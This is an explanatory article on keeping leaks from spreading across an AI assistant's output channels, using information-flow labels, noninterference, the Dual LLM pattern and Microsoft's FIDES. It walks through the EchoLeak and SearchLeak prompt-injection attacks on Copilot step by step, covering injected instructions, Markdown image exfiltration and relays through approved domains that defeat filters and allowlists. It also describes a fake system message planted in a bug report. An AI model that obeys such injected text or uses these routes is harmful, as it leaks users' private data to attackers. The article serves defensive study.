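# Isolating the Output Channels of an AI System So That a Leak in One Does Not Spread

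## What are an AI system's output channels, and what does isolating them mean?

Isolating the output channels of an AI system means building the system so that information exposed in one channel does not reach the others. An *output channel* is any path by which information leaves the system or one of its components, intended or not. A *leak* occurs when information reaches an observer whom the policy does not allow to have it. Computer scientists were already worrying about this problem in the 1970s, when they considered running someone else's program on private data, and much of the vocabulary in current work on AI agents comes from their work.

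### One assistant and its eight channels

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mailbox and bank account, answer the user, send email and write a log. The user asks whether she can afford an invoice that a plumber emailed her, and tells the assistant to reply with a payment date. The assistant finds the invoice, looks up the balance (£4,210), tells the user that she can pay, emails the plumber and logs what it did. The user is allowed to know the balance, but the plumber and the outside firm that stores the logs are not.

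The assistant runs a language model in a loop. In the version described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the surrounding program passes the model the conversation so far, and the model generates either a reply or a request to call a *tool*, a function such as "read emails" or "send message". The program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final reply. The *planner* is the component that decides which tool to call next. Because the model only emits text and the surrounding program determines whether a requested email is sent, that program is a natural place to block one.

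Give the assistant a second agent that handles payments, and a memory that lasts between sessions, and information can leave by eight channels:

| Output channel | In the example | Who can observe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | "Yes, you can pay it this week" | The user, and anyone she forwards it to |
| Reasoning trace (the text a reasoning model generates before its answer) | A calculation with the balance in it | The company that runs the model; the user too, if the product displays it |
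| Tool-call arguments | The recipient and body of the email | The company that operates the tool, and the plumber |
| Messages to other agents | A request to the payments agent | The receiving agent and whoever operates it |
| Shared memory | A note that the user has about £4,000 | Every agent and later session with access to the memory |
| Logs | A record of each tool call | Developers, support staff, the log-storage firm |
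| Generated files | A spreadsheet of this month's spending | Anyone who can open the folder |
| Traffic size and timing | The length and spacing of encrypted packets | Anyone on the network path, such as the internet provider |

Some output channels are easy to overlook because they look like inputs. If the assistant searches the web for reviews of the plumber, the search company receives the search terms, and a website's analytics may record the visit. Costa and colleagues assume an adversary who cannot see the model's queries and responses directly but can see effects such as that visit. Channels inside the system also have observers, so *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) includes shared memory and messages between agents in its list of seven channels.

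Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, made a list of this kind for ordinary programs. He considered a customer who runs a service on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the service's owner, which he called the confinement problem. Some of the paths he found were obvious, such as writing a file into the owner's directory or sending a message to a program that the owner controls. The others were not built for communication. Suppose the operating system refuses to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. A service with permission only to read the file can then signal one bit by holding it open or closing it, and the owner's program can read that bit by trying to open the same file for writing. The service could also encode data in its bill, or alternate between computing and reading from disk so that a program running alongside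 could detect the pattern from the speed of the machine.

Lampson sorted these paths into storage channels, legitimate channels and *covert channels*, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". The assistant's channels fall into much the same groups, with memory, logs and files as storage, the answer and the email as legitimate, and packet size and timing as covert.

Lampson also noticed that leaks are worse than ordinary faults because they generally leave the customer with nothing to notice, whereas a wrong result is itself evidence of a fault. This is an argument for preventing leaks by construction instead of waiting to detect them. Lampson's first rule was the strictest form of prevention, that a confined program shall make no calls on any other program. The rule is sufficient, but he called it quite impractical. An assistant following it could not email the plumber, for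 example. Practical isolation is therefore selective and keeps particular information out of particular channels.

### Prompt injection

The model reads the text of the plumber's invoice, so a dishonest plumber could add a line telling it to attach the latest bank statement to its reply. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions in text that its designers meant it only to read. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of her emails about a project to be sent to her manager, but one message in the mailbox contains an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and send the top email to an attacker.

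The attack is possible because the program gives the model the whole conversation, including the user's request and the tool results, as a single string. Each message has a marker for the role that produced it, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to treat a sentence from an invoice differently from one written by the user.

A leak can also happen without an attacker, so a defence that only recognises attacks would miss some leaks. Costa and colleagues point out that models misread what users want and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. For example, an assistant might tell the plumber in an email that the user has £4,210 because including it seemed reassuring.

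### Labels and how they combine

A *label* is a tag on a piece of data. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records how much to trust its source. *Information-flow control* means tracking labels through a computation and blocking any flow that the policy forbids. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist from one query to the next, traces both kinds of label to older security models. Confidentiality labels follow Bell and LaPadula's rule that sensitive data should not flow to destinations without authorisation for it, and integrity labels follow Biba's rule that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require trustworthy inputs.

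With two values for each kind there are four labels, and the plumber's case has an instance of every one:

| | Public | Secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Trusted** | The user's request | The bank balance |
| **Untrusted** | The plumber's website | The plumber's email in the user's mailbox |

(The request counts as public here because Costa and colleagues label user messages trusted and public by default.)

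When a program combines data, the result takes the stricter value of each kind. Suppose that the assistant writes a note from the bank balance, which is trusted and secret, and the plumber's website, which is untrusted and public. Neither label is stricter than the other overall, so the note cannot simply inherit one of them. It becomes untrusted and secret:

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

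The symbol ⊔, read "join", stands for the least strict label that is at least as strict as both of the labels being joined. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) writes the same four labels as sets of warnings: the empty set, {untrusted}, {secret} and {untrusted, secret}. Joining two labels then means taking the union of their sets, so a join can add warnings but never remove them.

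Real policies usually need to name people rather than use a single "secret" label. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data, and joining two labels keeps only the people in both sets. If the user and her accountant may read the balance, and the user and the plumber may read the invoice, only the user may read a note that draws on both. An integrity label is instead the set of people who might have written the data, and joining two labels keeps everyone in either set, because any of those people could have shaped the result.

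This arithmetic goes back to Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which argued that security classes naturally form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least class above both. She reasoned from what programs do with data. Suppose a policy let the sum a + b flow to some destination but forbade a on its own. A program could set b to zero, send the sum, and so deliver a. The class of a combination must therefore be at least as strict as the class of each part. It need not be stricter than the least such class, because if a and b may each flow to a destination separately, a program there could combine them anyway.

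In a conventional program, one can usually see which inputs went into a value. This is hard with a language model because its reply might draw on anything in the conversation, so Costa and colleagues give the reply the join of the labels on everything in the model's context. Once the conversation holds the balance and the invoice, every sentence the model writes counts as untrusted and secret, even a thank-you to the plumber. This is safe but often far too strict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists deciding which parts of a model's context to label and track separately as an open challenge.

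### Noninterference

Ideally, a labelling mechanism would provide a property called *noninterference*, which means that changing the secrets changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) set out the approach, modelling computer systems as abstract machines. SRI, the research institute where they worked, explains the idea using security domains, which are parts of a system with their own access rights. One domain does not interfere with another if no action of the first can influence the outputs that the second sees afterwards.

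For a program P that starts in some state and runs to the end, the condition covers every pair of starting states s₁ and s₂:

if public(s₁) = public(s₂), then public(P(s₁)) = public(P(s₂))

Here "public" means what the unauthorised observer can see. For the assistant, the condition compares two versions of the morning with the same request and the same public web pages, but a balance of £4,210 in one and £40 in the other. If the plumber is the observer, his invoice must also be the same in both, because he can see it. Noninterference requires that he receive the same email both times. This requirement is so strict that the assistant violates it by proposing to pay today when the balance is £4,210 and at the end of the month when it is £40, even though the email mentions no money except the invoice. If the designer wants the payment date to depend on the balance, they must either permit a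 deliberate release of information or accept a weaker property.

The formula as it stands assumes that the same start always gives the same result. Language models usually pick their words at random, so two runs may differ even when nothing secret has changed. For a random system the requirement is that the distributions match: for every possible public output o,

Pr[public(P(s₁)) = o] = Pr[public(P(s₂)) = o]

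Suppose the assistant opens its emails with "Happy to confirm" 50% of the time when the balance is low and 60% when it is high. The plumber could learn little from a single email, but someone who collected a few hundred under the same conditions could tell the two cases apart fairly reliably. The equation rules out this kind of leak.

The same definition covers integrity. As Garby and colleagues put it, if two sets of inputs differ only in their untrusted parts, the outputs may differ only in the parts labelled untrusted. An assistant with this property could still copy a sentence from a malicious invoice into a draft labelled untrusted, but the invoice could not alter any output labelled trusted.

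A proof of isolation covers only the outputs counted as "public". Denning left covert channels, such as a program's effect on system load, out of her model, and Costa and colleagues leave out timing and the length of network packets. A proof about the text of the emails therefore doesn't rule out a leak to an internet provider who watches the packets. So the list of channels has to come first, though Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

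### Isolation compared with filtering

A common alternative is to leave the assistant unchanged and *filter* its outgoing messages. The filter checks each message for known secrets, such as the digits of the balance or anything shaped like an account number, and blocks the message if it finds one. Isolation acts earlier, by keeping the secret from the component that writes to the channel. In the plumber's case, one part of the system could look up the balance and answer the user, while a separate model wrote the email. That model's conversation would contain the invoice and a payment date that the user picked, but no bank data.

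Filtering and isolation give different results when the secret changes form. A filter that looks for the balance "4,210" misses "a little over four thousand", and it misses the number if two digits go in one email and two in the next. It also misses an example attack from Garby and colleagues, in which injected code sends an email saying "rich!" if the balance is above some threshold. The word appears nowhere in the bank data, but the email's arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold. The isolated email writer cannot leak the balance in any of these ways, provided that the decision to run it does not depend on the balance either.

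According to *APPA* (2026), content filters do not combine into an end-to-end guarantee about the system. Two messages that each pass a filter may together reveal the balance. Labels were designed to provide such a guarantee. In Denning's model, a sequence of steps is secure if each step is secure. Garby and colleagues go further than *APPA* and call inspection an arms race that guarantees nothing. That seems right about guarantees, but a filter may still catch many careless leaks, where nobody is trying to get past it.

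Access control, the usual way of restricting software, does not solve the problem either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes it as a yes-or-no decision about whether the agent may use a tool, but the assistant needs both the bank and the email tool to do its job. The danger is that data will flow from one to the other. Asking the user to approve every email would cover that flow in principle, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such prompts.

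Isolation depends on correct labels and working enforcement code. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) assumes, as is common in this line of work, that the user, the planner's model and the tool implementations are all trustworthy. If the user types her card number into a request, a system that labels requests public by default will let the number flow anywhere public data may go. A filter for card numbers would probably catch it, which is a good reason to keep one on the output channels of an isolated system.

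## How does a leak in one channel reach another?

A leak can spread between two output channels when both depend on the same thing. The channels of an AI system share four things:

- The *context* is the text that the model reads before it writes, so a secret placed there for the sake of one output can turn up in any other.
- The *weights* are the learned numbers behind everything the model generates, so training aimed at one kind of output can alter the rest.
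- *Stored state*, such as memory, logs and saved files, carries what the system wrote in one session into later ones.
- *Physical resources*, such as the network and the processor, show outsiders the size and timing of activity even when encryption hides the content.

These routes often combine. Text in an assistant's memory has no effect until the program copies it into the model's context, which may happen long afterwards. Microsoft illustrates this with a hypothetical finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The click leaves text in the assistant's memory, and weeks later the assistant strongly recommends one cloud supplier for a contract worth millions. A secret in memory could travel the same way, although none leaks in this example.

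### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented leak through a shared context. Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. The research group Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and waited until June to publish so that Microsoft could finish the repair. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account.

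Copilot answers questions by *retrieval-augmented generation*. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, and puts the passages that look relevant into the model's context with the question. An email from a stranger can therefore end up in the same context as a confidential report.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study built from public information, describe an attacker with very little access, who cannot log in to Copilot or query it and can only send an email to someone who uses it. Copilot could not send email on its own. Its output was an answer on an employee's screen, so the design appeared to have no channel from the company's files to an outsider. The attack made one in five steps:

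1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions to write sensitive information from the context into a web address.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and the search brings the email into the context along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions, and its answer includes an image whose address contains the private information.
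4. The employee's browser displays the answer, and requests the image in order to do so.
5. The request reaches the attacker's server, which records the address and the secret inside it.

Aim Labs called this a *zero-click* attack because the employee never has to open the email or click anything in the answer. The employee does have to ask Copilot something, and Copilot's search has to retrieve the attacker's email. Ravia's team made retrieval more likely by writing one long email with sections on common workplace subjects. They assumed that the search splits long documents into pieces and compares each piece with the question separately, so each section would give the email another chance to be retrieved.

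According to *EchoLeak*, a summary by Aim Security, the attack could take anything in the context, including the entire chat history. Chat history is stored state, so a secret from an earlier exchange could leak through a later answer.

### Three barriers and what they assumed

Microsoft had put barriers at three points along this route. The first was a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections and stop them before they reached Copilot's model. This works only if an injection looks different from ordinary mail. Ravia's team phrased the email as instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Plenty of honest business email also consists of instructions to the recipient, so it is often impossible to tell from the wording alone whether a message is an attack. Ravia adds that good training data for such classifiers is scarce. More data would probably help them catch more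 attacks, but it would not remove the ambiguity.

Copilot removed links to external sites from its answers, and the designers assumed that this filter recognised every way of writing a link. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for web text that lets an author put a link's address either right beside the clickable words or elsewhere in the text. The filter removed links written the first way but missed those written the second way. It also missed images written the second way. The employee would have had to click a link, whereas browsers fetch images automatically.

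The last barrier was the browser, which enforced the page's *content security policy*, a list of the domains from which it may load images and other material. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, so the browser refused to contact it. Such a list works on the assumption that a request to an approved domain ends there. But one approved domain, belonging to Microsoft Teams, hosted a service that fetches whatever is at a web address it is given. Ravia's team therefore set the image's address to the Teams service and included the attacker's address and the secret in the request. The browser sent the request because the Teams domain was on the list, and the Teams server then contacted the attacker's server.

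Ravia's copy of the list has about thirty distinct entries, and roughly a third of them are wildcards that cover every subdomain. One wildcard covered SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites, where an attacker can set up a site like any other customer. The team's first relay used an attacker's SharePoint site, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the site, which the Teams service did not require.

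Copilot also normally names the sources behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email. The attacker wrote in the email that its "recipient" should not mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not list it as a source. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image, so there was little to notice, as Lampson had warned.

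Microsoft (2025) distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The classifier was probabilistic, while the link filter and the browser policy were deterministic. The deterministic barriers also failed, because even together they did not guarantee what the designers needed, which was that private data would stay inside the company. The filter guaranteed only that no external links in one notation would appear, and the policy guaranteed only that the browser would not contact unlisted domains directly.

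### How much the shared context explains

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, interviewed Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer. Gruss blamed a basic flaw in the design of agents, which use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He thought a lasting fix would need either models that better distinguish instructions from data or mandatory controls in the programs around them.

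Ravia calls the problem an *LLM scope violation*, in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that a specific name helps people build specific defences, and gives the example of the stack overflow, a memory bug for which engineers developed a dedicated protection. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name. He sees it as the old flaw behind all prompt injection, which is that all the text is joined into a single string.

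Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. His *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a later attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in which a poisoned web page led the model to collect login credentials and code from the user's workspace.

He seems right that the mechanism is familiar, but the shared context explains only how the secret got into the answer. The secret reached the attacker because displaying the answer sent a request over the internet. If the browser had loaded no images and Copilot had shown no external links, the employee would have seen an odd answer made up of data she was already allowed to read.

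### Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The work took five months, which Gruss told Goldman was a very long time for something like this. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found more problems in May. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had updated its products before the flaw affected any customers and was adding more layers of defence.

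SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. According to Aim Security, the flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10. In the statement, the spokesperson did not explain how Microsoft checked for earlier attacks, which would be worth knowing because the researchers designed the attack so that victims would not notice it.

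Reddy and Gujral describe two changes to Copilot. One strips incoming external content of embedded images and of links whose address is given separately. The other, which they say Microsoft reportedly made, lets organisations stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Aim's accounts leave it unclear whether such a setting existed before the repair. Ravia says that, to the group's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, while Aim Security's summary mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email but gives no date for it.

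Unlike the other repairs, excluding external email removes the attacker's text from the shared context. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) compares such a rule with a mail filter that blocks injections before they reach the mailbox. The article predicts that many people will prefer the filter because it acts earlier, though the rule also covers mail that has already arrived.

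The rule also has the advantage that it does not depend on detecting an attack, whereas the mail filter relies on the same kind of judgement as the classifier that missed the EchoLeak email. But a Copilot that cannot use external email is much less useful. For example, it could not find the plumber's invoice or answer it.

### SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak became public, the security company Varonis reported getting data out of Copilot by a similar route. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The flaw's catalogue number is CVE-2026-42824.

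This time the instructions came from a search query contained in a link to the search page, rather than from an email that Copilot had retrieved. Copilot treated the query as a request from the user. The victim had to click the link, but ordinary checks for malicious links did not block it because it led to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot then searched the mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image. Even a title can be valuable to an attacker, because some services put login codes there.

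The rule against external email would not have stopped this attack, because Copilot took its instructions from the link. The attack would also be difficult for a system of labels to handle, because Costa and colleagues label user messages as trusted by default, and here an attacker had written the user's message. But a confidentiality label on the mailbox would still have been correct, and a system that enforced it could have stopped the email title from leaking.

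Copilot had a sanitiser for dangerous output. It wrapped the answer in a marker that makes a browser show formatting code as plain text, so that no image loads. But Copilot displays an answer piece by piece as the model generates it, and the sanitiser ran only at the end. The browser requested the image as soon as the code for it appeared, and that request leaked the email title before the sanitiser ran.

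The content security policy blocked direct requests to the attacker, as it had in EchoLeak, and an approved service again passed the data on. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, lets people search with an image by giving its address, which Bing's servers use to fetch and analyse the image. Varonis made the image in Copilot's answer load through Bing, with the attacker's address and the email title inside the request. Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025.

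Microsoft published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, on 4 June 2026, eleven days before Varonis's account. The advisory says that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw and that customers needed to do nothing, and it lists exploitation as "No". The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* likewise describes the attack as a proof of concept.

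Microsoft's advisory rates the flaw critical but scores it only 6.5 out of 10. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue, gives it 7.5, according to The Hacker News. The advisory does not say whether Microsoft moved the sanitiser, closed the relay through Bing or did both.

### Displaying an answer can send data

In both attacks, the answer was meant for one employee, who was allowed to see everything in it. But the employee's browser also processes the answer. If the answer contains an image address written by the model, the browser makes a network request to display the image, and the model has chosen the contents of that request. A list of output channels that has only "answer to the user" therefore omits a sink, the server that receives the request.

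Microsoft's classification of EchoLeak is consistent with this reading. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* records the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output before a "downstream component" uses them.

An approved relay extends the channel further, because the browser's policy controls only the first step of the journey:

browser → Bing, and Bing → any address; therefore browser → any address

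Allowing Copilot's page to load images from Bing is reasonable on its own, and so is allowing Bing to fetch images from the web. Together, the two permissions connect Copilot's answer to a server the attacker controls, although the policy treats them as separate. To check what an allowlist permits, a designer has to find out where each approved domain can forward data. A single approved service that fetches any address it receives can let data reach any server on the internet. Wildcards make this much harder to check because they approve every service on a domain, including services added later.

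Varonis recommends reviewing allowlists for services of this kind and sanitising output at the moment of display. When an answer appears piece by piece, the program would have to hold back each fragment until it had checked that it was safe to show. This might delay the text slightly, but it would remove the gap that SearchLeak used.

Reddy and Gujral recommend allowlists without wildcards, and a proxy that fetches an image only if its address carries a valid signature. A model tricked into writing a new address could not produce the signature, but the protection would fail if the application signed every address the model wrote. They also set out which defences should stop which steps of the attack. They based this assessment on reasoning about the design and ran no experiments.

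A simpler defense is for the program never to load an image from an address that the model wrote. An assistant for email and documents could probably manage without such images, but a shopping assistant would lose a good deal. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had blocked data theft through Markdown images after a report by the researcher Johann Rehberger, and that it looks for variants of each reported flaw. SearchLeak got past whatever blocks were in place by 2026, which suggests how hard it is to cover every form of image and every place where an answer can appear. Label-based enforcement would not require a list of those forms. If the answer inherits a secret label from the context, the program can refuse any request that would carry part of the answer to an outside server.

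## How can a system keep secret data out of the channels that do not need it?

Label-based enforcement alone makes an assistant frustrating to use, because one secret in the model's context restricts everything the model writes. The assistant is much more useful if the bank balance stays out of that context unless the model needs it.

This is possible because the surrounding program controls what the model reads. A *basic planner*, as Costa and colleagues call it, adds every tool result to the conversation, as the assistant in the plumber's case does. The program could instead store a result elsewhere and give the model only a name for it.

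### The two-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant that works this way. It has two language models and a piece of ordinary software:

- The *privileged model* takes requests from the user and can call tools. It is the planner, and it never reads untrusted text.
- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker might take control of it at any moment.
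- The *controller* is the ordinary software. It runs the tools, stores their results, and passes data between the models and the user.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply.

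An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it never reaches the model with tools. That model must not see the summary either, because an injected instruction could make the quarantined model repeat the attack in its output. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model picks from a fixed list of categories and the controller checks the choice before passing it on.

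Willison designed the pattern to contain untrusted text, but hiding data behind variable names also helps protect secrets. A planner that has never read the balance cannot type it into an email, but it can still insert the name of the balance variable, and the controller will fill in the number. Hiding the secret from the planner therefore doesn't limit where the secret can be sent.

Willison gave separate rules for systems that mix untrusted content with private data. Such a system should call only services that it can trust not to leak the data, and should not produce outbound links or images. He described data theft through an image address two years before EchoLeak became public. He called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

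### How FIDES handles a tool result

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to the variables and checks them before a tool runs. It works as follows:

1. The context starts with the label of the user's request, which is normally trusted and public.
2. A tool runs and returns a result with labels attached. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own, so that an email's timestamp is trusted while its subject and body are untrusted. The result also takes on the labels of the tool call and its arguments.
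3. FIDES compares each part of the result with the context. If the part's label is no stricter than the context's, the model sees the data. Otherwise FIDES stores the data in a new variable, along with its label, and shows the model only the variable's name. The context keeps its old label.
4. The model requests the next tool call, using variable names as arguments where it needs them.
5. FIDES replaces each name with the stored data, which keeps its own label. The call now has one label for the decision to make it and a separate label for each argument.
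6. The program checks the call against the tool's policy and runs it only if it passes.

In symbols, the model sees data with label ℓ only if

ℓ ⊑ ℓ_context

where ⊑ means "is at most as strict as". If the context is trusted and public, FIDES hides an untrusted email. If the context is already untrusted and secret, FIDES leaves the next email in view, because that email cannot make the label any stricter. Willison's design would hide it anyway. Costa and colleagues argue that selective hiding is equally secure and gives the planner more to work with.

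A planner can sometimes complete a task without reading the hidden data it involves. In one test, the user asked the agent to find the chat channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. FIDES hid the channel names and messages from the planner because outsiders could have written them. The planner requested the messages in each channel and received lists of variable names. One list was empty, so the planner added Alice to that channel, passing along the channel's name without having read it.

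The example also shows that hiding a list's contents can leave its length visible. Seeing the length was helpful here, but the number of emails from a hospital might itself be secret. A designer can hide the length too by giving the whole list a strict label, which makes FIDES replace the list with a single variable.

When the planner needs to know what is in a variable, it can use an `inspect` tool to copy the data into its context, which then takes on the stricter label. Alternatively, it can use a `query_llm` tool to send the data to a quarantined model and store the answer in a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the labels on the context and on every variable that the quarantined model read. The planner and the quarantined model need separate conversations, but the same language model can fill both roles. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o for both in most of their tests.

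### The two policies

FIDES uses two basic rules for tool calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper from the same group, calls them *trusted action* and *permitted flow*.

Trusted action applies to consequential calls, such as making a payment or deleting a file. The program allows such a call only if trusted data alone shaped it:

label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) = (trusted, anything)

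Permitted flow applies to calls that send data out. Let R be the set of people who can read the channel, such as the recipients of an email, and let S be the set of people who may read the data. The program allows the call only if

R ⊆ S

so everyone who will receive the data must already have permission to read it. For public data, S includes everyone and the rule always passes.

Permitted flow limits what an email can contain, but a malicious invoice can still make the assistant send one. The plumber might get his own invoice back, but not the balance. Trusted action stops the invoice from triggering the email at all. On its own, though, it lets the assistant send a secret to anyone if the decision came from trusted data, on the assumption that the user intended it. Such releases are a form of *robust declassification*, in which an attacker cannot trigger the release of a secret.

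Taken literally, trusted action would make an email assistant almost impossible, because the assistant could never send text drawn from an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule in their tests to check only the label on the decision to make the call, not the labels on the arguments. Sending an email had to satisfy either the relaxed rule or permitted flow, transferring money had to satisfy the relaxed rule, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both the relaxed rule and permitted flow.

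Ignoring all the arguments seems too permissive for email. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a report "to the address in Sam's message". A quarantined model extracts the address, and the planner passes it to the email tool without reading it. An attacker who can tamper with the message can choose where the report goes, but the decision to send it is still trusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a version that would catch this by requiring the call and the recipient, but not the body, to be trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* likewise lets the policy specify which arguments must be trusted.

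### One task, three planners

An example adapted from Costa and colleagues shows what the hiding achieves. The user tells the assistant, "Summarise my top three emails and send them to a colleague," and gives the colleague's address. A plumber, a bank and an accountant each sent one of the emails to the user alone. Costa and colleagues let only an email's sender and recipients read it, so only the user may read all three. Any text based on all three has the label (untrusted, {user}).

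| Step | Basic planner | Variable-passing planner | Planner with a quarantined model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receive the request | Context is (trusted, public) | Context is (trusted, public) | Context is (trusted, public) |
| Read the emails | Model sees the text; context becomes (untrusted, {user}) | Model sees the name `#emails`; context stays (trusted, public) | Model sees the name `#emails`; context stays (trusted, public) |
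| Summarise them | Model writes the summary | Model inspects `#emails` and writes the summary; context becomes (untrusted, {user}) | Quarantined model writes `#summary`; context stays (trusted, public) |
| Label on the decision to send | (untrusted, {user}) | (untrusted, {user}) | (trusted, public) |
| Label on the summary | (untrusted, {user}) | (untrusted, {user}) | (untrusted, {user}) |
| Trusted action, relaxed | Fails | Fails | Passes |
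| Permitted flow | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Result if either rule is enough | Blocked | Blocked | Sent |

The basic planner fails as soon as it reads the emails, even if they contain no attack. The program cannot determine whether the request to send a message came from the user's instruction or from something the plumber wrote, because both would produce the same kind of tool call with the same label.

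The variable-passing planner could have forwarded the three emails in full, because it can attach `#emails` to a message without reading the contents. It fails because summarizing the emails requires reading them, and in this design only the planner's own model can do that. Once the planner opens the variable, it is in the same position as the basic planner.

With a quarantined model, the planner chooses the tool and the recipient using only the user's request. An instruction in one of the emails cannot redirect the message or add a second message. It can still corrupt the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to return nothing.

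If the colleague had written one of the three emails, she could also exploit this design by including an instruction to copy the other two in full. The quarantined model might follow it, and the program would send her the result because the decision to send it was trusted. The user agreed to share a summary, but the relaxed rule does not check how much of the original text the summary contains.

All three planners can use the same fixed sequence of calls for this task, whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such tasks *data independent*. Other tasks are *data dependent*. For example, the right calls for "create a calendar event if any of these emails asks for a meeting" depend on what the emails contain. The planner then needs some information about the hidden data, and FIDES can limit that information to a yes or no.

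### Mistakes by the planner

The summary fails the permitted-flow check even when the planner uses a quarantined model, because the colleague was not among the emails' original readers. FIDES sends it anyway because the user's request led to the decision. This is presumably what the user wants, but FIDES makes the same exception when the planner makes a mistake on its own.

Suppose FIDES has stored the bank balance in a variable, and the planner needlessly adds that variable to its email to the plumber. FIDES trusts the decision to send the email because the planner has read only the user's request, so the plumber learns the balance. Costa and colleagues assume that a release from a trusted context is intentional, although they also warn that models make such mistakes without any attack.

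If the email tool required both rules, the program would block this email, but it would also block the summary that the user had explicitly requested for the colleague. In both cases the planner makes a trusted decision to send a secret to someone who is not on the secret's list of readers, so the labels do not distinguish the two cases. A sensible compromise might be to require both rules and ask the user whenever permitted flow fails.

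*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes a way to ask the user for approval less often. Its planner, Prudentia, has access to the labels and the policies, so it can avoid plans that the program would block. It can also ask the user to *endorse* untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. For example, if an email contains a to-do list with ten consequential items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

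The designers considered an equivalent for secrets, which would let the user relabel private data as less confidential, but decided against it. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve individual calls. That seems right for the balance, because the user may be happy for her accountant to see it, but relabelling it as public would let the plumber see it too.

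The published tests provide little evidence about hiding secrets from the planner, because Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data and relied on the policies to protect confidentiality. In that setup, a trusted secret such as the balance would enter the planner's context, and the model could write it directly into an email. The FIDES design covers secrets because it compares both parts of the label, but the experiments did not test that part of the design.

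### FIDES as a Microsoft product feature

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. This version uses three levels of confidentiality (public, private and user identity) instead of sets of readers. For each tool, a developer can refuse calls from an untrusted context and set the highest confidentiality level the tool accepts.

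The announcement describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent can read and write project files and post public comments. An attacker submits a bug report that ends with a fake system message containing instructions to read `.env`, a file of project secrets, and post its contents as a comment.

Suppose the model reads the report and follows its instructions. The report has made the context untrusted and public. The program lets the agent read the file, which makes the context untrusted and private. The agent then tries to post the comment, but the comment tool accepts only public data, so the program blocks the call or asks a person to approve it. Although the secret is in the model's context, it doesn't reach the comment unless a person approves the call.

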